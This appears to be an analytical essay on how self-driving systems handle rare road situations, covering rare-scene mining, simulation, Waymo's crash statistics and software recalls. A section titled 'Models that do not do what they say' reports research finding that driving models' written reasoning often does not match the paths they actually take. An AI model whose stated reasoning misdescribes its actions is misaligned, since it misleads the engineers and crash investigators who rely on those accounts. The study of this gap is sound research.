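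In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the automated search picked out 6,888 miles, or about 0.1 per cent. Human reviewers kept 30 per cent of those, or about one in every 3,000 miles driven.

These situations are rare, but far more common than the events that matter most in calculations of fatal crash rates. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter them in about four of those miles. The search criteria included construction detours and groups of cyclists, which most drivers have encountered.

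*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar search to collect 20,000 clips from the recordings of Motional, a robotaxi developer. Gemini rated each clip's difficulty from 1 to 10 based on the front-camera video. People checked the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 82 per cent of them. A clip qualified only if something unusual affected how the car had to drive. For example, a man in a dinosaur costume on the sidewalk would count only if the car had to brake or steer around him.

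According to Kannan's *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* (2026), Motional selected these 105 hours of driving from 10,000 hours of recordings. That is about 1 per cent, more than thirty times Waymo's share. Difficult scenes are unlikely to be thirty times as common on Motional's routes. The percentages mostly reflect how each group searched, because Motional's engineers had already filtered the recordings and the two groups used different criteria.

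In both projects, people reviewed only the scenes the software had selected. They could remove ordinary scenes selected by mistake, but they couldn't recover rare scenes the software had missed.

### Mobileye's case against simply adding data

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, argue that collecting more of the same data is too slow. They run Mobileye, so they are also promoting the company's own alternative. In many machine-learning systems, error falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of training examples and α is often less than 0.1. Even if α is 0.1, reducing the error from 10^(−2) to 10^(−6) takes 10^40 times as many examples.

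They attribute the small exponent α to a heavy tail combined with uncertainty about the right answer. If the i-th most common situation has a frequency proportional to i^(−β), they derive α = (β − 1)/(2β), which is 0.1 when β is 1.25. A simpler model, in which the developer permanently fixes each kind of situation the first time it occurs, gives α = (β − 1)/β, or 0.2 for the same tail. In real driving, one example often isn't enough to learn from, because a situation may have several good responses and the recording shows only one.

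The figure of 10^40 applies to a developer who only adds ordinary driving data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that searching for rare scenes and simulating them already make learning more efficient. So their argument supports choosing data carefully, but it is little help in estimating how far rivals who already do this are from safe driving.

Their other argument concerns what training tries to minimize. Suppose a car always fails to recognize a motorcyclist who has fallen and is lying in the road. This is so rare that it hardly affects the model's average error, so ordinary training puts almost no pressure on the model to fix it. Mobileye proposes this objective instead:

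min over θ of max over s of E[loss(f_θ(x), y)], where (x, y) is drawn from G(s)

Here θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts, and f_θ is the resulting model. The letter s stands for a kind of situation that someone can describe in words, such as a fallen motorcyclist, and G(s) supplies many variations of it. Each variation has an input x and a correct answer y. The developer looks for the described situation in which the model does worst on average, trains the model on variations of it, and then looks again. Averaging over many variations keeps a single mislabeled picture from dominating the training.

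In one of Mobileye's examples, an AI system called Meteor examines cases where a model failed to detect people and suggests that the model relies on seeing a head, torso and legs together. Meteor then searches millions of hours of recordings for scenes matching phrases such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood". If the model does significantly worse on these scenes than on average, Meteor accepts the explanation and passes the examples on for training. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) also describes Genario, a program that generates further examples with different weather, lighting and road layouts.

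Meteor deliberately ignores what Mobileye calls "black swans", combinations of conditions too unusual to recur. That saves effort, but whether an event counts as unrepeatable depends on how specifically it is described. The exact sequence in which a Nissan knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise car will never recur, but the more general failure of a car driving on after hitting a person easily could.

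Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua believe that developers with the right tools can list the long tail of rare situations, but Kannan says there are far too many edge cases to think of them all. Mobileye's method has to start from a failure, so it should work well on weaknesses that have already appeared in recordings, but it can't show how many have not appeared. Mobileye gives no measurements of how much Meteor has improved its cars' driving.

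### Generated scenes

When recordings contain too few examples of a rare situation, developers can generate more. Waymo (2026) described a world model, which generates what a car's cameras and lidar would record as the car moves through a scene. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a model that Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied collection of videos, so Waymo's model can draw on scenes that its cars have never recorded. Engineers can control the scene by typing a description, placing other road users or changing the weather. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street with floating furniture.

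The model can also start from a real drive and change what the car does. Older simulators that reconstruct a scene from recordings tend to fail when the simulated car leaves its original path, because no camera recorded the view from there. Waymo says its model fills in the missing views realistically.

These are company claims, and Waymo doesn't say how much the model has improved its cars' driving. Realism is hard to check for the rarest scenes, because Waymo has few or no lidar recordings of real tornadoes to compare with the generated ones. Generating a scene also doesn't guarantee that the car will handle a similar situation on the road. Two months after Waymo published its flood scene, one of its empty cars drove into high water in San Antonio, an incident the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin mentions in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*.

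Scenes reconstructed from real footage are easier to check than invented ones. Ghosh and colleagues built their simulated work zones from dashcam videos recorded in 17 US cities, using nearby Google Street View pictures to work out the scale and position of everything in each video. They replayed the original driver's path in each simulated scene. The real driver had got through without incident, so a low driving score probably meant the reconstruction was wrong. Of 4,244 scenes, 2,201 passed. This check doesn't work for an invented scene, because nobody has driven through it.

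Simulated scenes also have commercial uses. Waymo says it can use them to test whether a car that yielded could safely have "driven more confidently", which would make trips faster. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo expects the model to help it expand into more markets.

### More data or better reasoning

People can often handle a situation they have never seen by reasoning about it. If a ball rolls into the road, a driver slows down because a child may follow. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that the main obstacle for self-driving cars is shifting from perception to reasoning. The survey suggests using models trained, like chatbots, on large amounts of text and images. Such a model can describe the scene and its planned action in writing before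 it chooses a path.

Comparing these models requires a way to score driving in rare scenes. A common measure is the distance between the model's path and the human driver's, but this penalizes a model for swerving left around an obstacle if the driver swerved right. For WOD-E2E, trained raters scored three possible paths for each scene. They started from 10 and took off two points if the path was unsafe, illegal or late to react, and one for needless braking or delay. A model gets the score of the path it matches best, reduced if the match is poor, but never less than 4.

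Training a simple model on WOD-E2E's rare scenes raised its score only from 7.14 to 7.22. The best score among the published methods that Xu and colleagues compare was 7.99, from Poutine, a model that writes out its reasoning. Poutine's reinforcement learning also used the raters' scores as the reward, so it was trained for this particular test. Writing out reasoning gave no clear advantage in this comparison, since two other models that did so scored 7.56 and 7.74, while two that didn't scored 7.72 and 7.78.

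Huang and colleagues ran a better-controlled test by training the same model with and without explanations of the clips. Gemini wrote the explanations, and people corrected them. The explanations covered where things were, why the driver acted as he did, and how risky the alternatives would have been. The researchers' score runs from 0 to 100 and falls sharply if the model's planned path causes a collision or leaves the road.

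| What the model learned from | Writes out its reasoning before choosing a path | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An older Motional dataset of mostly ordinary driving | No | 52.6 |
| Motional's rare scenes, with the driver's path only | No | 65.0 |
| The same, with explanations of the driver's decisions | No | 70.9 |
| The same, with explanations of the driver's decisions | Yes | 70.2 |
| The same, with all three kinds of explanation | No | 73.1 |

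Switching from general driving data to rare scenes added about 12 points, and the explanations added another 8. Differences in cameras and other equipment may explain part of the first gain, but the explanations were the only change behind the second. This suggests that the two approaches work well together.

Having the model write out its reasoning while driving did not help, and it increased the time to choose a path from 0.2 seconds to 1.7. At 40 mph, a car travels about 12 feet in 0.2 seconds and 100 feet in 1.7. The model evidently learned something from the explanations during training that it could use on the road without writing them out.

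The test can't show whether the car would recover from a mistake, because other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the model does. Even after training on questions about the clips, the models almost never predicted another road user's path over the next five seconds to within a meter, though they could usually judge whether an alternative action would be risky.

### Models that do not do what they say

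Engineers would like to use a model's written reasoning to understand its driving. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is possible in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*. They collected a thousand unusual scenes, the KITScenes LongTail dataset, and gave its test scenes to ten models. A program compared the steering and speed changes described in each model's reasoning with the path the model then generated. In one scene, a model's reasoning described the right side of its lane as closed and a plan to slow down and steer slightly left, but its path went straight on at the same speed.

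The models' descriptions fully matched their paths in only 3 to 50 per cent of scenes, depending on the model. To test whether the text or the path was better, the researchers fed the described actions into a simple simulation of a car's movement. The resulting paths scored higher than the originals for eight of the ten models.

The two exceptions were Nvidia's Alpamayo models, which planned the best paths of the ten models. Their paths completely matched their own text in only about 15 per cent of scenes, but were usually better than the paths the text described. Preventing the newer model from using its text only changed its score from 5.06 to 5.10 out of 10. Both models still chose mostly sensible paths when the researchers made the text nonsensical.

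Wagner and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reasoning models handle rare scenes better than other end-to-end models. But the models they compared also differed in many other ways, and one of the four driving models with reasoning scored below two of the three without it. The reasoning probably doesn't explain much of the advantage, since removing it made so little difference.

They also think the text is more trustworthy for checking a model than people assume, because it usually describes a better action than the model takes. That might help someone improve the model, but it would mislead a crash investigator, who needs to know why the car acted as it did and would instead find a sensible plan that it didn't follow.

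### Recognizing trouble and falling back

A developer who can't make the car handle a situation can limit the conditions in which it drives. In June 2026, for example, Waymo suspended highway driving after several of its cars entered closed stretches of highway, Slotkin writes. Such a restriction needs no retraining, but the company loses rides. It also works only for conditions that the company can define in advance, such as highways or heavy rain, and the company can't predict where a police officer will wave a car through a red light.

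When a car meets a situation its developers haven't prepared it for, it has to detect that something is wrong and then stop safely or request help. Detection is difficult because machine-learning models often make high-confidence predictions in situations unlike anything in their training data. Engineers can train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning, but models trained on the same recordings may all make the same mistake.

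If the car does ask, a remote assistant may be able to help. LexisNexis carries a news report that describes how robotaxi operators around the world use such staff to varying degrees. Koopman regards today's robotaxis as joint systems of computer and human, because the staff sometimes make decisions that safety depends on, such as whether a traffic light is red. He argues that four conditions have to hold:

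1. The car must know when to ask. If it doesn't recognize that it needs help, it carries on doing something it hasn't learned to do.
2. The assistant must understand the situation, which may require knowing what happened earlier. A live picture of someone on the ground doesn't show whether the person tripped or the car hit them.
3. The assistant must have enough time and control to solve the problem. Understanding a complicated scene can take tens of seconds, and a company may not allow its staff to move a car remotely.
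4. Dangerous mistakes by assistants must be rare enough. A car that asks about the color of a light can't be expected to notice that the answer is wrong, so the company has to train and monitor its staff.

The Cruise dragging incident did not meet the third condition, because the car started moving again before the contractors had connected. The company must also be able to afford enough assistants for the number of cars that need help at once.

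### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut electricity to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark across nearly a third of the city. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of trips and disrupted traffic.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But they sent so many requests for human confirmation that a backlog formed, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Normal service resumed by Sunday evening, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

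The cars met Koopman's first condition in that they requested help. They may have done so too readily, since their software already had a suitable rule, which was to treat dark signals as four-way stops. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and the requests had worked during smaller power cuts.

A remote assistant looking through one car's cameras would see a dark traffic signal but might not know how far the power outage extended. Waymo could have used a map of the outage to inform its whole fleet at once. It has since begun giving its cars information about regional outages.

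The third condition was clearly not met, because the assistants did not have enough time to answer every request. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 1,000 cars share 20 assistants, who take 30 seconds over each request, so they can answer 40 a minute. If each car needs help about once an hour, about 17 requests arrive each minute and hardly any car waits. If each car needs help after every 12 minutes of driving, the assistants can't keep up, and the queue grows until about half the cars are stopped, each waiting more than 12 minutes for an answer.

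There is no sign that the fourth condition failed. Slotkin reports no crashes or injuries, so any wrong answers apparently did no serious harm.

Slotkin considers the event more a failure of public perception than of safety, because the cars stopped when in doubt, as Waymo intended. He is right that stopping was better than guessing. But hundreds of police and fire crews were out directing traffic, and Waymo says the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Stopped cars can also delay fire engines, and crash statistics don't count those delays.

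Waymo expects the information about outages to help its cars cross dark intersections more decisively, which should reduce the number of requests. Fewer requests also make it less likely that a person will catch a car's mistake there. Koopman wants companies to have enough assistants available for a sudden surge, and to plan for hurricanes and earthquakes before they experience one. More assistants would not help if an earthquake cut their connection to the cars.

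### Which methods let the car do more

| Method | Effect on what the car can do | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on rare cases, recorded or generated | Increases it | Reduces harm in those cases, if the retraining works |
| Testing in generated scenes | None directly | Reduces harm if the developer holds back a version that fails |
| Narrower operating conditions | Reduces it | Reduces harm in the excluded conditions |
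| Safe stop | None | Reduces harm to people in or near the car, but may obstruct others |
| Remote assistance | Lets the car complete trips it could not complete alone | Reduces harm if Koopman's four conditions hold |

Developers can work around rare cases by narrowing the car's operating conditions, having it stop safely, or giving it remote assistance. Only narrowing the conditions makes the car less useful. A company needs the car to be able to stop safely before it can remove the driver, even though stopping does not help the car handle a difficult situation. Remote assistance also lets a company offer driverless rides before its software can handle everything on the route. Koopman thinks robotaxis would not currently be viable without remote assistance, except under very restricted conditions.

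## Rare cases at the scale of 2025 and 2026

Waymo was providing about 150,000 paid rides a week in October 2024. By May 2026 it was providing more than half a million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, and its cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a driver. Waymo served five areas in November 2025 (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*) and 15 a year later (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

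Waymo's recall filings roughly show the size of its fleet, because the cars share software and a recall usually covers nearly all of them. The filings covered 1,212 cars that ran 2024 software, 3,067 cars in December 2025 and 4,488 in November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 of the cars operate in Los Angeles.

Tesla's driverless service is much smaller. It began in Austin in June 2025 with selected customers and a safety monitor in the passenger seat, according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that some of the Austin cars had started carrying passengers without a monitor. Tesla later launched the Cybercab there, a two-seater designed without a steering wheel or pedals, and NHTSA opened an investigation into it a day later. Tesla's customers drive a huge number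 of miles with driver assistance, but those miles are weak evidence of how well its cars drive unsupervised.

Amazon's Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and, like Tesla, has not matched Waymo's scale. Waymo's closest rival in size is probably the Chinese company Baidu, which reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, mostly in Chinese cities. But nearly all the detailed crash comparisons concern Waymo.

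### How often Waymo's cars crash

Skeptic's essay, which is sympathetic to driverless cars, summarizes the main studies:

| Study | Driverless miles | What it counted | Human comparison | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal paper by Waymo employees, 2024 | 7.14 million | Crashes with a reported injury | 2.80 per million miles, against Waymo's 0.6 | 80 per cent |
| The same | 7.14 million | Crashes reported to the police | 4.68 per million miles, against 2.1 | 55 per cent |
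| Journal paper by Waymo employees, 2025 | 56.7 million | Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | Human drivers in the same areas | 96 per cent |
| The same | 56.7 million | The same, with an airbag deployed | Human drivers in the same areas | 91 per cent |
| Insurance study by Waymo and Swiss Re | 25.3 million | Claims for bodily injury | Claims from over 200 billion miles of human driving | 92 per cent |
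| The same | 25.3 million | Claims for property damage | The same | 88 per cent |

Some of these reductions rest on very few events. The injury rates in the 2024 paper imply about four injury crashes for Waymo, where human drivers would have had about 20. If the human rate is exact, the 95 per cent interval for the reduction runs from roughly 50 to 95 per cent. For police-reported crashes, Waymo had about 15 where human drivers would have had about 33, and the interval runs from roughly 25 to 75 per cent. Waymo's advantage is too large to be due to chance, but its size was uncertain in the early data. The 2025 paper, which covered eight times as many miles, found significant reductions in injury crashes, airbag crashes and crashes with suspected serious injuries. It found no significant increase in any of the 11 types of crash it examined.

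Waymo had an interest in all of these results. Skeptic makes the fair point in favor of the Swiss Re study that insurers are paid to price risk and have no reason to be impressed by technology. However, Waymo co-wrote that study, and liability claims count only crashes for which someone sought payment from Waymo's side.

NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) mentions supportive outside analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI. It also discloses that Google helps fund NPR. The journalist Timothy B. Lee writes Understanding AI and in March 2025 wrote an Ars Technica analysis of Waymo's crashes, so the two analyses may amount to only one outside check.

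Skeptic also cites a 2024 study in *Nature Communications* that compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. The automated vehicles did better in most conditions but worse at dawn and dusk and when turning. The study is weak evidence about Waymo either way, because it mixes two very different kinds of automation and compares only crashes, which can't show how often either group crashes per mile.

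The evidence so far does not settle whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* (Wilkins, December 2025) reported that the company had not yet caused a human death. The fleet had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week, so it had driven roughly 140 million by then. By the 3/n rule, that record is consistent with a death rate of up to 2.1 per 100 million miles, almost twice the national rate. Drivers with the national average death rate would cover the same distance without a death about one time in five.

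Even this calculation is too favorable to Waymo, because the national rate counts every road death, whoever caused it. However, large reductions in serious injuries make a higher death rate unlikely, unless the cars have a rare but unusually deadly type of failure.

### New roads, old averages

Waymo updates its crash comparison as its cars drive more miles. The table sets the company's claims beside the changes in where it drove.

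| Date | Change in the service | Waymo's claim at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| November to December 2025 | Freeway rides open to the public in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix | 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes and 80 per cent fewer injury crashes |
| April to June 2026 | Service in ten cities by May; tighter weather limits from April; freeway rides stop in May and resume from June 25 | 92 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes |
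| August 2026 | Larger service area in California, including Sacramento and San Diego | |
| November 2026 | Service in 15 metropolitan areas; freeway rides stop again | 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer injury crashes |

The December figures come from BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, the June figure from Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*, and the last pair from Potter. The claimed reductions grew slightly as the service expanded, so harder driving has not visibly worsened the average.

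If the average includes all the miles since the service began, though, it could hide a good deal of worsening. Suppose the cars injured people at 20 per cent of the human rate over their first 100 million miles, and then at 40 per cent over 25 million miles on new kinds of road. The injury rate would have doubled, but the claimed reduction would fall only from 80 to 76 per cent. To show how the cars do on freeways, Waymo would have to report freeway crashes and miles separately and compare them with human drivers on freeways. The two journal papers can't be used for this, since the data in the second end in January 2025, ten months before the public could ride on freeways.

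The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, while the crash rate per million miles fell. Residents could therefore see many more of these crashes even though each car was getting safer.

### Six recalls in eighteen months

Waymo filed six software recalls between May 2025 and November 2026, and few of them took any cars off the road. Each recall describes a particular failure, so the recalls are more informative about rare cases than the crash rates are.

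| Filed | Cars | What the car perceived | What it did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, chains and gates | 1,212 | The barrier, though sometimes poorly | Drove into it, in 16 known collisions | Software, on every car by December 2024 |
| December 2025, school buses | 3,067 | A stopped bus that the car seemed to be obstructing | Slowed or stopped, then drove past | Software, on every car by November 17, 2025 |
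| May 2026, flooded roads | 3,791 | Water that might be too deep | Slowed and drove in | Tighter limits on weather and roads, with a final remedy to follow |
| June 2026, freeway road works | 3,871 | In some cases no work zone, in others a different hazard that it treated as more important | Drove into closed areas, in 13 known events | Software and more remote assistance |
| November 2026, closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Unclear | Entered closed lanes, in 11 known events | No freeway trips until a software remedy is ready |
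| November 2026, police hand signals | 4,488 | An officer's signal, after which something hid the officer | Stopped, then moved off and hit a vehicle | Software, on every car by November 6, 2026 |

In at least four of the six cases, the car detected what it needed to respond to, at least some of the time, but responded wrongly. The flood recall is the clearest example. On April 20, 2026, an empty car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be impassable, but the car drove on at reduced speed, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Engadget reports that the flood swept the car away.

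Slowing down had worked when Google's car met the woman chasing a duck, because a slow car can stop if things get worse. It doesn't help with deep water, where the only safe choice is to stay out. Waymo tightened its weather limits the same day, but in May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were still entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

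The official record can lag behind events, as it did with Waymo's collisions with chains and gates. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and cited seven collisions, and Waymo later reported nine more, none with injuries. Waymo says it was already working on the problem when the investigation began. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), every car had the new software by December 26, 2024, but Waymo did not decide on a recall until May 2025, and did so to meet its reporting obligations. Waymo says the update made such collisions much less likely, but does not say that they stopped.

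The filings on barriers, floods and road works all date the affected software back to March 17, 2022. Waymo's cars had therefore lacked the ability to handle these situations for years, and the gaps became apparent as the fleet grew and drove in new places. By contrast, a new release introduced the school-bus failures described in the December recall.

### Freeways

Google had wanted to drive on freeways since it began its self-driving project in 2009. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told reporters before the public launch in November 2025 that freeway driving is "very easy to learn but very hard to master." Freeway traffic all moves in the same direction, and there are usually no pedestrians or traffic lights, so ordinary driving is simpler than on a city street. But mistakes happen at higher speed, and Waymo's engineers warned at the launch that road works and police activity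 can also differ from those on city streets.

In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix and into planned construction zones, once on April 11 and five times on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given its cars better information about closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into the road works. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had failed to recognize the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

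One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that there were construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and that his car sped up. He and his fiancée thought they were going to die. Police chased the car, which eventually left the highway and pulled over in a residential neighborhood.

Waymo's fix addressed both possible causes. The new software was better at recognizing construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car if it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and let remote assistants do more for a car that had entered one. Waymo resumed freeway driving from June 25.

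It lasted about four and a half months. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. On November 5, three cars entered road works on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280, a car came up behind highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing all traffic (a "traffic break"). The car tried to pass them and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

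California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety." It pointed out that the November incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrections. Waymo then stopped offering freeway rides in its other markets. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that losing freeways in California can change the routes, length and cost of rides, so the ban makes Waymo less competitive with Uber and Lyft.

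Waymo stresses that nobody was hurt. The two freeway recalls cover 24 known events without a collision, so by the 3/n rule the chance of a collision per event could still be as high as about one in eight. Several cars often made the same mistake on the same day, presumably in similar conditions, which makes the 24 events even weaker evidence than 24 independent ones would be. People on foot were working in some of these closures, and the DMV didn't need to wait for one of them to be hit before acting.

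### The officer who disappeared

The other November recall followed a collision on May 8, 2026. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a mocking article on a car-enthusiast site, gives the most detail. Officers were directing traffic at an intersection, and one signaled a Waymo robotaxi to stop. The car stopped, but passing traffic then hid the officer and the intersection looked clear. The car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The outline matches what Waymo told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times.

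If this account is right, the car interpreted the officer correctly but failed to use that information a few seconds later, when it could no longer see him. Uber's software made a broadly similar mistake in Tempe when it discarded Elaine Herzberg's positions from a few seconds earlier.

Waymo began installing its remedy in mid-September and finished on November 6, almost six months after the collision. It changed the school-bus software faster, within about two months of the first event it knew of, but the results were worse.

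### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA later said the car passed the bus's extended crossing arm, close to children getting off, and then drove down the other side of the bus past the stop arm. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, called the incident an "edge case."

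Atlanta's schools counted six cases of Waymo cars ignoring stopped school buses between May and November 11, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The Austin school district counted 19 from the start of the school year to late November, about 1.5 a week. In one Austin case, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

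Waymo's own monitoring found its first case of the fault on September 22. A car slowed to 5 mph for a bus, then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. In October, Waymo's engineers traced the fault to the August 20 software release, which had caused the software to classify cars as being in the bus's way. On October 30 the company decided to release a correction before the next regular update, and it installed the correction on every car between November 5 and 17.

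Austin's officials didn't think this was enough. They asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had solved the problem, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Waymo "respectfully declined to stop operating," the district's police chief told CNN. On December 1, after a 20th citation, the district released its videos. Waymo announced the recall four days later.

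The district also tried to help Waymo train its software to deal with school buses. Recordings of buses are most useful if a car doesn't recognize a bus or doesn't detect that its lights and stop arm are on. They would do little about the problem Waymo had diagnosed, in which the car recognized the bus and drove on to get out of its way.

The cars kept passing buses. BGR reports that Austin listed at least five violations after Waymo told the district that the problem was fixed. Most of those probably happened while Waymo was still updating the fleet, since at the time of the recall Wilkins mentioned only one confirmed violation after November 17. More followed in 2026, and the NTSB is investigating incidents on January 12 and 14, the second of which involved a bus on a special-needs route.

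NHTSA began reviewing the remedy on November 6, 2026, in a recall query that covers 2,895 cars. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date Waymo said it had finished the remedy.

The update may still have helped, even though most of the incidents came after it. The fault had existed for less than three months before the remedy was complete, while NHTSA could count incidents for almost a year afterwards, in a larger fleet. Even if the update had halved the rate of incidents, most of them could still have come after it. But the continued violations make Waymo's earlier confidence look premature. It had said in December 2025 that its cars were now better than human drivers around school buses, and had turned down Austin's request partly because it rated the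 risk lower than the district did.

The August release probably wasn't the only cause. Atlanta's count goes back to May. Waymo also told NHTSA that its engineers had been looking into "increased rates" of cars passing buses, which suggests that some cars passed them before the increase. By mid-November the two districts had counted about 25 cases, and Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault it had found. Police don't issue a citation every time, so the fault may have caused more than 12 cases. Still, the update could have completely fixed that fault and left others in place.

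Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. At the earlier rate, Austin's school district alone would have recorded about 30 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks between April and early November. Unless police or the district became much less strict, the cars have improved a great deal. If so, the improvement took months longer, and presumably several more updates, than Waymo expected when it declared the problem solved.

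Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers around stopped school buses is hard to check. Human drivers pass them too, and Waymo's Safety Board considered how often before deciding on the recall. But the filing gives no rates for human drivers or Waymo's vehicles, and a fair comparison would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered.

### How a safer fleet keeps making the same mistake

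After such incidents, Waymo's defenders usually cite its crash record, and its critics cite the incidents. Both can be right, because one rare situation barely changes an average over all driving.

The school bus violations show how small the effect on the overall injury rate is. At one and a half violations a week, Austin would see about 54 in a 36-week school year. If one in 100 of them injured a child, which is a pessimistic assumption, that would be about one child every two years. A fleet that drives two million miles a week, with the injury rate from the 2024 paper, has about 62 injury crashes a year, so the extra injuries would raise its rate by less than 1 per cent. Waymo could still truthfully report about 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

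Waymo's cars are better than human drivers at avoiding common kinds of crash, because they react quickly and are never impaired by alcohol, phones or fatigue. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Skeptic reports that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6, which removes almost nine-tenths of the energy of the impact. The child had minor injuries. Waymo says its simulation suggests that a human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed.

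That may be true, but a careful driver might have gone more slowly there from the start. NHTSA (2026) notes that it was drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Quick reactions make up for a lot of missing caution, which helps explain how cars that misjudge unusual situations can have such a good injury record.

Human mistakes are also more varied. A person who drives past a stopped bus may be distracted, in a hurry or ignorant of the law, and the next driver will most likely stop. Waymo's cars share their software, so when one mishandles a situation, the next often will too. This is why five cars entered road works in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another. Each was making the mistake for the first time, and nothing in the software allowed later cars to learn from earlier ones.

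Shared software also has an advantage, which Skeptic emphasizes. One good update improves thousands of cars, whereas when a human driver gets a ticket, at most that driver learns from it. But a bad update spreads the same way. Waymo finished rolling out its August 2025 release in mid-September, and the first known case of the new school-bus fault occurred within about a week.

Skeptic blames much of the worry about robotaxis on the availability heuristic, the tendency to think something is common because examples come easily to mind. It asks journalists to report miles driven alongside each incident. This is good advice for a single crash, but less so for repeated failures in one situation, where miles are the wrong denominator. If a fleet drives two million miles a week and illegally passes one stopped bus, the rate per mile is equally tiny whether it met ten stopped buses or ten thousand.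 The useful figure is the share of stopped buses the cars passed illegally, or the share of closed lanes they entered.

Averages also don't show who bears the risk. Passengers and most pedestrians are probably safer with Waymo's cars than with human drivers. But someone repairing a freeway at night may well be less safe, because the cars have repeatedly driven through the cones that close off work zones, and the crashes the fleet avoids elsewhere don't protect that worker. The California DMV's order reflects this difference, since it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but let them continue on ordinary streets, where most of their good record comes from.

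## Is this work safety research or capability research?

Waymo will presumably have to show that its driverless cars can stay out of closed lanes before they return to California's freeways. The engineering needed for this would protect road workers and also restore a service that passengers pay for, so it is both safety work and capability work. Since 2020, researchers who worry about much larger risks from AI have argued about which of the two matters more, often using self-driving cars as an example. They disagree mainly about how a company with a product to sell uses an improvement in reliability.

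### "Not really AI safety"

Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, wants to prevent AI from causing human extinction. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he said he had heard many times that "self driving car navigation is not really AI safety". He asked what AI safety could be if it didn't include stopping AI-driven cars from crashing.

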